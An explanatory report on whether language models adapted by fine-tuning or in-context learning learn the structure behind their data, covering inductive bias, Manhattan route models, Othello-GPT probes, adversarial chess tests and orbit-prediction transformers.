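# Do language models adapted to new tasks learn the underlying structure? Inductive biases and world models

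## What it means for a language model to learn the structure behind its data

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence, usually the next word or word fragment in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually to improve the predictions. Most sequences given to these models come from some process, such as a writer following a grammar, two players following the rules of a game, or a planet moving under gravity. A model that predicts well may have learned something about that process, or it may have learned surface patterns that fit the training examples but are not the rule that produced them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to such shortcuts, which work well on standard tests but fail under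 harder conditions. A model that has learned the rule and one that has learned a shortcut are hard to tell apart until conditions change. The difference becomes important when someone adapts a model trained for one purpose to another.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and in-context learning

In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the leading models at more than a trillion weights and their pre-training data at tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the starting weights as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For GPT-3,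 OpenAI's 2020 model, that means 175 billion numbers for each new task.

Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reduce the number of trained parameters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to add to it. The correction is the product BA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have fewer than 100,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original before training.

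Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what the thin matrices can hold. Equal scores need not mean equal solutions, however. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the weights that the two methods produce. The LoRA versions contained prominent new directions with little resemblance to anything in the pre-trained weights, and the fully fine-tuned versions did not. (In one test at a very high rank, the LoRA version lacked them too.)

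In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts examples or a description of the task in the prompt, and the model continues from there. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, liken fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. They taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with both methods and checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning generally worked better on the language that the examples came from. On altered languages the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original. When a model had only partly learned a grammar, the two methods ranked strings in much the same way, but the rankings grew less similar as proficiency increased. The difference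 between the methods sometimes matters, and where it does not, this report uses "adaptation" for both.

### States and world models

The state of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that are enough to determine what can happen next. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the state is the position on the grid. A game that opens with a cross in the centre, a nought in a corner and a cross on an edge reaches the same position as one in which the two crosses are played in the opposite order, and the order has no effect on what can happen afterwards. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) represent states with a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input sequence x, so two sequences that lead to the same position have the same φ. A task belongs to the world these states describe if its correct answer y depends only on the state, so that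 y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

A world model, in the broad sense, is a representation of a domain's states and how they change, but usage varies widely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) found the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and even systems that choose actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a narrower sense, considering only whether a network represents the current state and not whether it can work out the results of actions.

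Researchers who say a language model has a world model may mean any of three things. The first is that its outputs obey the rules of the domain, as when every move it proposes in a game is legal. The second is that an observer can read the state of the domain from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. The third, and most demanding, is that the model uses the state when it meets a new task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly divides the evidence into behavioural, representational and mechanistic, and rates all three kinds as growing for world models. Its mechanistic evidence comes from experiments in which editing a model's internal representation of a game board changed the moves it made. These experiments show that the model uses the state on the task it was trained for, but not that it would do so on a new task.

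A model can predict well without representing the state behind its data. In noughts and crosses, a program that records only which squares are full will never propose an illegal move while the game is running. But it does not distinguish noughts from crosses, so it would be useless for the new task of judging who is about to win. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a more extreme example, a lookup table that lists the next position for every sequence of moves. Its predictions are perfect, but they see no sense in calling it a model of the game. A network can also encode the state without using it. Suppose that its activations fall into two blocks, one of which encodes the state, and that the later layers use only the other. An observer could easily read the state from the activations, but it would not affect what the network does.

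In astronomy, accurate prediction came before the general law. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, and he could predict their positions very precisely. His geometry did not explain why the orbits are ellipses, and it could not be extended to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws explain the ellipses and also apply to other problems, such as calculating the force on a body, which Kepler's scheme did not include. Vafa and colleagues use this history as an analogy for whether language models learn the structure behind their data, and they tested the question on a model trained on orbits.

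### Linear probes and causal interventions

A linear probe tests whether a state can be read easily from a model's activations. The researcher runs the trained model, without changing it, on many inputs whose true state is known, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum of them to some quantity of interest, such as the contents of one square of a board. If the weighted sum also predicts the quantity on new inputs, the activations carry that information in an accessible form. The readout has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the state by itself, and the result would then describe the readout instead of the model. For example, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, probed an orbit model's internal codes for position and obtained a fit of about 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which means the codes captured the overall layout of positions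 but were imprecise in the details. A probe may also fit well because the information was already easy to read from the raw data. Language models hold a rough linear map of the world's places, but simple counts of which words occur together already contain a good part of such a map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple readout of the raw input would fail.

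Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information the probe found. The researcher changes or deletes part of the internal activity while the model is running and observes the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give an early example, a network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time. A single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters fixed that unit at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The unit therefore affected the output, but only one aspect of it, because a review's sentiment does not determine the next character.

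### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

Researchers usually use probes and interventions to examine a model on the kind of input it trained on. How the model will handle a new task is a separate question, because a new task comes with few examples, and those examples never determine the answer. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Asked what it returns for 0, nearly everyone answers 0, assuming that f(x) = x. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the three observations just as well and gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and an equal number of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

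Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, for any two learning methods A and B, A outperforms B on unseen cases for as many possible target functions as B outperforms A. This holds even if A selects whichever method scored best on held-out data and B selects the one that scored worst.

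Suppose a learner must answer a yes-or-no question for each of n possible inputs and has seen the answers for m of them. The remaining n − m answers can take 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ combinations. For any one unseen input, the answer is yes in half of these combinations and no in the other half, so any guess is right in exactly half of them. Every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all functions, is therefore 50 per cent.

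Learning works in practice because some functions occur more often than others in the world, whereas the no free lunch theorem counts them all equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that almost all possible functions are patternless, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than a full list of their values. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Neural networks are also biased towards patterns with short descriptions. For example, GPT-3 favoured number sequences that short formulas can generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights. A learner's preference for some of the functions that fit its data over others is called its inductive bias.

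A general preference for simplicity does not determine whether a model learns the structure or a surface pattern. The surface pattern is often simpler, and Ebtekar and colleagues stress that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. A bias's past success does not settle this either, because choosing a bias by its record on earlier problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same count applies.

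A world model rules out most functions and leaves those that depend on the state. A model that has learned it should therefore treat inputs with the same state alike when it makes predictions on a new task after a handful of examples. Vafa and colleagues built their inductive bias probe on this idea. The probe adapts a model to many small artificial tasks.

### Two rules that agree in every training example

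For example, suppose a model has to learn which strings of brackets are acceptable. The rule might be that a string needs equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Or it might be that the brackets must nest properly, which also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened.

| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training |
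| `()()` | yes | yes | training |
| `())` | no | no | training |
| `(((` | no | no | training |
| `)(` | yes | no | test |
| `())(()` | yes | no | test |

A model that counts and a model that checks nesting both score 100 per cent on the training strings, and both would do the same on any further strings of that kind. Only the last two rows can distinguish them.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this experiment at scale, training 270 small networks on a million bracket strings on which the counting and nesting rules agreed. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings where the rules disagree, one group of networks accepted nearly all of them, as counting requires, and another rejected most of them, as nesting requires. A small third group judged these strings by the first bracket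 alone. It could not have used that rule on the familiar strings, because the rule would have misjudged half of the unacceptable ones. Networks with a single layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers sometimes did, depending on the training settings and on the random numbers that training started from.

The same networks show why interventions can be hard to interpret. Some contained components that visibly tracked nesting, and these networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. But when the experimenters deleted the components one type at a time, they found that some types had made the networks less likely to follow the rule.

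Pre-training can change which cue a model relies on when more than one fits its training data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on sentences in which a grammatical cue and a surface cue always coincided. In one task, every acceptable sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had the word "the" before "a". The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the cues conflicted. Versions with little pre-training used the surface cue, even though they could classify sentences by the grammatical feature when the training data left no alternative, and so must have represented it. Only the version pre-trained on about 30 billion words used the grammatical cue with some regularity. RoBERTa is tiny by present standards and the word counts are no guide to current models, but the experiment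 clearly separates representing a feature from relying on it.

Warstadt and colleagues also replaced between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the training sentences with ones where the cues conflicted. Models with more pre-training generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the grammatical rule.

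## Models trained on street routes and board games

In the bracket and grammar experiments, the researchers could write down both candidate rules and look for strings on which the rules differed. A city or board game has too many states for that, and a model may get some states right while failing to tell others apart. But researchers know the true states exactly, so they can compare a model's behaviour with a complete map or rulebook.

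### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence contained the origin, destination and turns of one journey, with the turns written as compass directions. The models never saw a map, and their only task was to predict the next item in the sequence.

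The researchers took the origins and destinations from taxi records but constructed the journeys themselves. One dataset held 2.9 million shortest paths. Another held 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which they found after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic. A third held 91 million random walks.

All three models did very well by the usual measures. For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Nearly every predicted turn was legal. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations in more than 90 per cent of cases.

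However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a game's structure. The noughts-and-crosses program made legal moves while tracking only which squares were full. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme case, a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

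### Two tests from the Myhill-Nerode theorem

A better test covers more than the next move. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, applies to systems with a finite number of states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. Two histories of moves are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. In the smallest description of the system, each state corresponds to one class of equivalent histories. Histories that reach the same state must therefore allow the same continuations, and any two different states must differ on at least one continuation, which is valid from only one of them. That continuation may be long. In the Connect Four variant, two boards with plenty of room in every column allow the same moves for many turns and differ only once a column fills up.

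The compression test compares histories that reach the same state, which for taxi routes means the same current intersection and destination. The researchers took two routes to one state, had the model generate 30 continuations after the first, and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. A continuation counted as accepted if the model gave every turn a probability above 1 per cent. If the model rejected any continuation, the pair scored zero.

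The distinction test takes routes to two different states and compares the shortest continuations that separate them. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that actually separate the states. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model also treats as separating.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
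| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection read by linear probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 1% of turns | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
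| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of turns | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for about half the states it allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. Its score on this second test, called compression, was 100 per cent when only the next turn counted, so the inconsistencies appeared only further along the route. A pair of routes fails if even one turn in 30 continuations falls below the threshold, so a score of 50 per cent does not mean that half of the model's turns are wrong.

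### The reconstructed map and forced detours

To make the inconsistencies visible, the researchers drew the map that the models' routes implied. They kept the real intersections and generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of them. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false street only when a route took a turn that did not exist. For the random-walk model, the map contained streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, the researchers mislabelled random turns in correct routes, at the same error rate as the model. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, which suggests that the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

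The researchers then forced detours by giving each turn a fixed probability of being replaced with another legal one that still allowed the model to reach the destination. The shortest-path model produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time without detours, 69 per cent with detours at 1 per cent of turns, and 8 per cent with detours at 10 per cent of turns. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with detours at half of all turns. With detours at three-quarters of turns, it fell to 74 per cent, or to 51 per cent if each detour was the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

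A model with a correct map would have handled the detours, so the collapse of the shortest-path models is strong evidence that they had not learned one. The random-walk model's map was also incoherent, yet the model tolerated far more disruption than most drivers will ever meet. An incoherent map shows that a model has not learned the structure, but it does not reliably predict how soon the model will fail.

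Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap when they prompted general-purpose language models with seating puzzles for three people. The state in these puzzles is the set of arrangements that the clues so far still allow. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often treated a new clue as possible after one set of clues and impossible after another, even though both sets left the same arrangements open.

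### Othello-GPT and its internal board

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires replaying the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from 20 million Othello games of random legal play. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the untrained network. The researchers then picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Memorisation could not explain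 the model's accuracy, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had error rates above 20 per cent. Probes with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent on the trained network and about 26 per cent on an untrained one. The researchers then changed the network's activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

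A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model does represent the board linearly. Its linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and were 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for linear probes trained on colour. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot follow the switch. Adding a single vector to the activations was now enough to flip a square in the model's representation, and left an average of 0.10 errors.

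*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats such results as evidence that language models internalise the rules of a system rather than only memorising patterns. The probes and interventions support the claim that Othello-GPT represents the state of the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but they provide much less evidence about how it computes the representation.

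### The "bag of heuristics" reading

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers for sequential calculation. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network's predictions of legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than its full internal board. They suggest that simpler calculations may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves.

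Researchers who traced individual units of the network in 2024 found many narrow rules. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are full, and it makes the network more likely to classify B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is often right, but it is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the other side, and later layers have to correct it. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. On this reading, the network arrives at a nearly perfect board by adding up many local rules of thumb rather than applying the rule of Othello itself.

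The two accounts are compatible, since a network can represent a state accurately and still compute it with many local rules. But a single general rule would work even in unfamiliar positions, while a collection of local rules may fail in cases that the training games didn't require it to cover.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. It still played legally in 99 per cent of games when random detours replaced half of its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when detours replaced one move in ten. The linear probe and the test of next-move legality had not revealed this difference.

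Models trained on random data did best in both Manhattan and the board game, but the random datasets were also much larger. The championship collection contained about 140,000 games, against 20 million random ones. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether the variety of the random data or its quantity made the difference.

### The inductive bias probe for finite states

All the tests so far use the task that the model trained on. The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025, adapts the model to new ones. The simplest version applies to a finite number of states and yes-or-no answers. (A more general version handles numerical answers, such as those in the orbit experiments.)

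The researcher tosses a coin for each state and gives every input that reaches that state the resulting label, 0 or 1. A small sample of labelled inputs forms a dataset D. The model is fine-tuned on D, which produces a prediction function m_D, and its guesses on other inputs are recorded. The researcher repeats this with fresh coin tosses and computes two quantities from the guesses:

- R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′).
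- D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Neither measures accuracy. If a state does not occur in D, its label could be either 0 or 1, and no guess is wrong.

A line of five positions shows how this works. A walker starts at position 1 and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay put, without leaving the line. The sequence "R" ends at position 2. The sequence "R, L, R" goes to 2, back to 1 and to 2 again, so it ends in the same state. The sequence "R, R" ends at position 3. Suppose that a model, fine-tuned on five small datasets, makes these guesses:

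| Dataset | After R (position 2) | After R, L, R (position 2) | After R, R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guesses for "R" and "R, L, R" agree in four of the five datasets, so R-IB is 0.8 before any rescaling. They differ in the third dataset, which could not happen under a rule that depends only on position. D-IB uses the two pairs of sequences that end in different states. "R" and "R, R" agree in two datasets, and "R, L, R" and "R, R" agree in three. Five of the ten comparisons therefore agree, and D-IB is 0.5.

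In this example, the best expected D-IB is 0.5. Two positions with independent coin tosses receive the same label half the time, so even a model that represented the positions perfectly would give matching predictions for half of such pairs. Random guessing would give an R-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. On that scale, the example would have an R-IB of 0.6 and a D-IB of 1.

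Both measures are necessary. A model that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, since it gives the same answer for any two routes to one state, but its D-IB is zero. The probe depends only on whether two inputs share a state, not on how the network encodes that state. This is an advantage over linear probes, which failed on Othello until researchers looked for "mine" instead of "black".

### Scores on the line and in Othello

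The researchers compared five architectures. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also carry a compact memory. The transformer can draw directly on every earlier step in the sequence. All five models first learned to predict the next move, and their top prediction was always legal on the five-position line and legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The researchers then created 100 datasets of 100 examples for each domain and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on every dataset.

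| Pre-trained model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The models scored well on a line of two positions, but their scores declined as the line grew to five, and the transformer did worse than the others throughout. The transformer's result is striking because the task is so small. A hundred examples cover five positions many times over, so a model that sorted sequences by position would only have to learn five labels.

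In Othello, the pre-trained transformer was no better than an untrained copy at treating games with the same board alike (0.703 against 0.708), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). Pre-training had made it good at proposing legal moves but had not made it group games by board by default.

Two details of the method limit these results. The Othello inputs were all openings of at most ten moves, drawn from 210 orders of the same ten moves. The researchers chose them so that a model could not score well simply by checking whether two games contained the same moves, but they cover a very small part of the game. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. The probe therefore measures how a model behaves with a given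 amount of data, which should be reported with every score.

A network that represents the board almost perfectly may still do badly, because its activations also hold other information, such as the order of the moves, that can fit a hundred labels as well as the board can.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next move, and two different boards can have exactly the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models treat such boards as the same, which would mean they group games by legal next moves rather than by board.

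To test this, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs whose legal moves differ. A model that merges boards with the same legal moves should distinguish the first kind of pair less well. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, and Mamba scored 0.485 and 0.729. All five architectures scored lower on the first kind. The gap also appeared on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same moves and the two ends do not, though the transformer's gap there was small (0.626 against 0.710, each with a standard error of about 0.04).

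A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model to output the full board after each move. Its boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real boards, so in those cases the model had recovered enough of the board to play legally.

This account explains why next-move tests are so easy to pass, since a model can merge boards with the same legal moves without lowering its score. But the account is incomplete, because a model that grouped games only by their legal moves would never separate two boards that share them, and all five architectures scored well above zero on those pairs. It also cannot explain low R-IB scores, because two games that reach the same board always have the same legal moves.

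### Transfer to new questions about the board

Despite the low scores, pre-training did help with some new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about an Othello board: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Pre-training helped every architecture on all three questions. On the first, the transformer's accuracy was 0.754 without pre-training and 0.956 with it.

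The untrained copy of the transformer had better probe scores than the trained one but transferred much worse, which is awkward for the probe. The researchers nevertheless report a strong correlation between probe scores and transfer, and conclude that models with better scores transfer better. For each network, they divide R-IB by 1 − D-IB. They report correlations between this ratio and accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on the three questions, but do not give the signs.

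The published scores do not support that conclusion. Recalculating the correlations across all ten networks (five architectures, each with and without pre-training) gives values of nearly the same size as those reported, but negative, so networks with higher scores were less accurate. Much of the effect comes from the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while every other network has a ratio between 1 and 5. The correlations are still negative among the five pre-trained networks alone, at roughly −0.6 to −0.7, but five points are too few to support a conclusion.

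The probe also differs from the transfer tasks in what a network must learn. When the task is to predict which side has more discs, the answer changes gradually with the board, so a network can use partial information about many squares. The probe's labels are random, so similar boards may have opposite labels. The evidence supports the claim that these networks do not extrapolate by board state when they have few examples, but it does not show that a low probe score predicts poor performance on a useful new task.

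### Adversarial chess games

Forced detours test a model on moves chosen at random or because the model gives them low probability. A more demanding test is to search for moves that make the model fail, as Balogh and Jelasity (2026) did for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every valid sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

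Researchers trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. An attacking program then played white against each model, making only legal moves. Its strongest strategy was to choose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The researchers ran every attack from 1,000 different openings.

None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets proposed legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against the model trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games. The adversarial detours from the 2024 taxi study succeeded in only 52 per cent of games, compared with 67 per cent for random moves. Othello-GPT may therefore have performed so well under detours partly because the attack was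 weak, although Balogh and Jelasity did not test Othello.

The results also help separate the effect of the training data's variety from the effect of its quantity. Larger datasets made the models more robust in every case. When models were trained on only 500,000 games, the strongest attack almost always succeeded, whether the games were random or high quality.

The models trained on large collections of human or expert games at first seemed the most robust because they had learned to play sensible moves, which kept the game in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with 60 random legal moves instead of a normal opening, the success rate of the strongest attack on a model trained on 16 million human games rose by 48 percentage points, to 86 per cent. Many models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the limit in their training data. The rules of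 chess do not change at that point, so a model that followed them should not have failed there.

The study also casts doubt on how far these networks use their internal boards. A linear probe could read the board from the final layer, but attacks that tried to corrupt this board were weak. When an attack did lead a model to predict an illegal move, the probe's board usually still showed that the move was illegal, so the prediction contradicted correct information in the network. For the next-move model trained on human games, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 19 per cent of such cases.

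This does not necessarily contradict the Othello interventions, because the two studies examined different layers. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed several layers of Othello-GPT, starting in the middle of the network. The chess probes read only the last layer, by which point nearly all of the calculation is over. A board found there may be left over from earlier steps, and the chess results do not rule out that the network used a board earlier.

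### Training models to predict their own next state

A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so ordinary training doesn't require it to summarise the past as a state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds this requirement. During training, a small second network receives the transformer's internal summary at one step, together with the next token, and tries to predict the summary at the following step. The transformer learns to produce summaries that make this prediction possible while it learns to predict the next token.

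They prove that if both predictions are perfect, the summary must contain everything in the past that matters for the future. The summary gives the probabilities of the next token, and the summary and that token together give the next summary. Repeating these steps gives the probabilities for the rest of the sequence without using the past again. The proof does not guarantee that two histories with the same state will have identical summaries, because a summary may also contain details that don't affect the future.

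On the Manhattan random walks, the new method raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under heavy detours from 85 to 95 per cent. The false streets in the reconstructed map became sparse and mostly local. The effective number of dimensions in the summaries fell from 160 to 53.

Part of this improvement comes from longer training. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data, compared with one in the original study, and their standard transformer did better than the original on both compression (0.65 against 0.50) and detours (85 against 74 per cent). A transformer that learned to predict several future tokens at once also reached 95 per cent under detours, although its compression score was only 0.64. In a test on ordinary text with models of 1.3 billion weights, the new method raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 58.8 to 59.2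 per cent. The Manhattan results all concern routes, which the models were trained on, and do not test how the models would adapt to a different question about the city.

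## Models trained on planetary orbits

The positions and speeds of planets vary continuously, so two planets are almost never in exactly the same state. A test on orbits therefore has to measure whether a model treats similar states in similar ways, whereas a test on a city or a board game can compare histories that lead to exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues extended their inductive bias probe to continuous states and applied it to a transformer they had trained on simulated solar systems. The model predicted positions almost perfectly but failed when they fine-tuned it to predict forces. Two later studies dispute what this failure means. One attributes it to how the coordinates were represented in the model's input, and the other to fine-tuning itself.

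### Ten million simulated solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The shapes of the orbits followed those of known planets around other stars. The simulation included the gravitational pull between each planet and its star but not the much weaker pull between planets.

Each training sequence listed the coordinates of the star and the planets at regular intervals, 1,000 observations in all. The interval was one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half, and a token at the start indicated which. The sequences contained no masses, speeds or forces.

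The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the sun). The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict which bins the next position would fall in. They also tried continuous coordinates, but bins worked better.

The model's predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When predicting one step ahead, the model had a mean squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position. At a hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

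In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its star consists of their two masses, relative position and relative velocity, which take six numbers to describe in a plane. These numbers determine the planet's future orbit and the force on it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model generalised from this state when it learned a new task.

### Extrapolative predictability and the oracle

The probe for yes-or-no labels checks whether a model gives two inputs the same answer. With numerical answers, exact agreement is too strict, so the general probe measures how well the guess for one input predicts the guess for another. Vafa and colleagues call this extrapolative predictability. For inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, it is

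I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = − min over h of the average over D of ℓ( h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ) ).

As before, m_D is the model after fine-tuning on a small dataset D. ℓ is a penalty for error, and h is a simple function that may convert one guess into the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the guess unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so the formula reduces to minus the average squared difference between the two guesses. A value of 0 means that the model always makes the same guess for both inputs, and a large negative value means that the guesses differ widely on average.

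Even a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics perfectly would give different answers for different states, so the researchers built an "oracle" as a baseline for these numbers. The oracle is a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions. It fits the same small datasets, and its predictions show how far apart the answers for any two orbits should be.

In the following invented example, orbits A and B have nearly the same state and orbit C has a very different one.

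| Dataset | Oracle, A | Oracle, B | Oracle, C | Model, A | Model, B | Model, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

For the oracle, the predictability is −1 for A and B and −15 for A and C. For the model, it is −12 for A and B and −1 for A and C. The model has extrapolated based on some other feature that A and C share.

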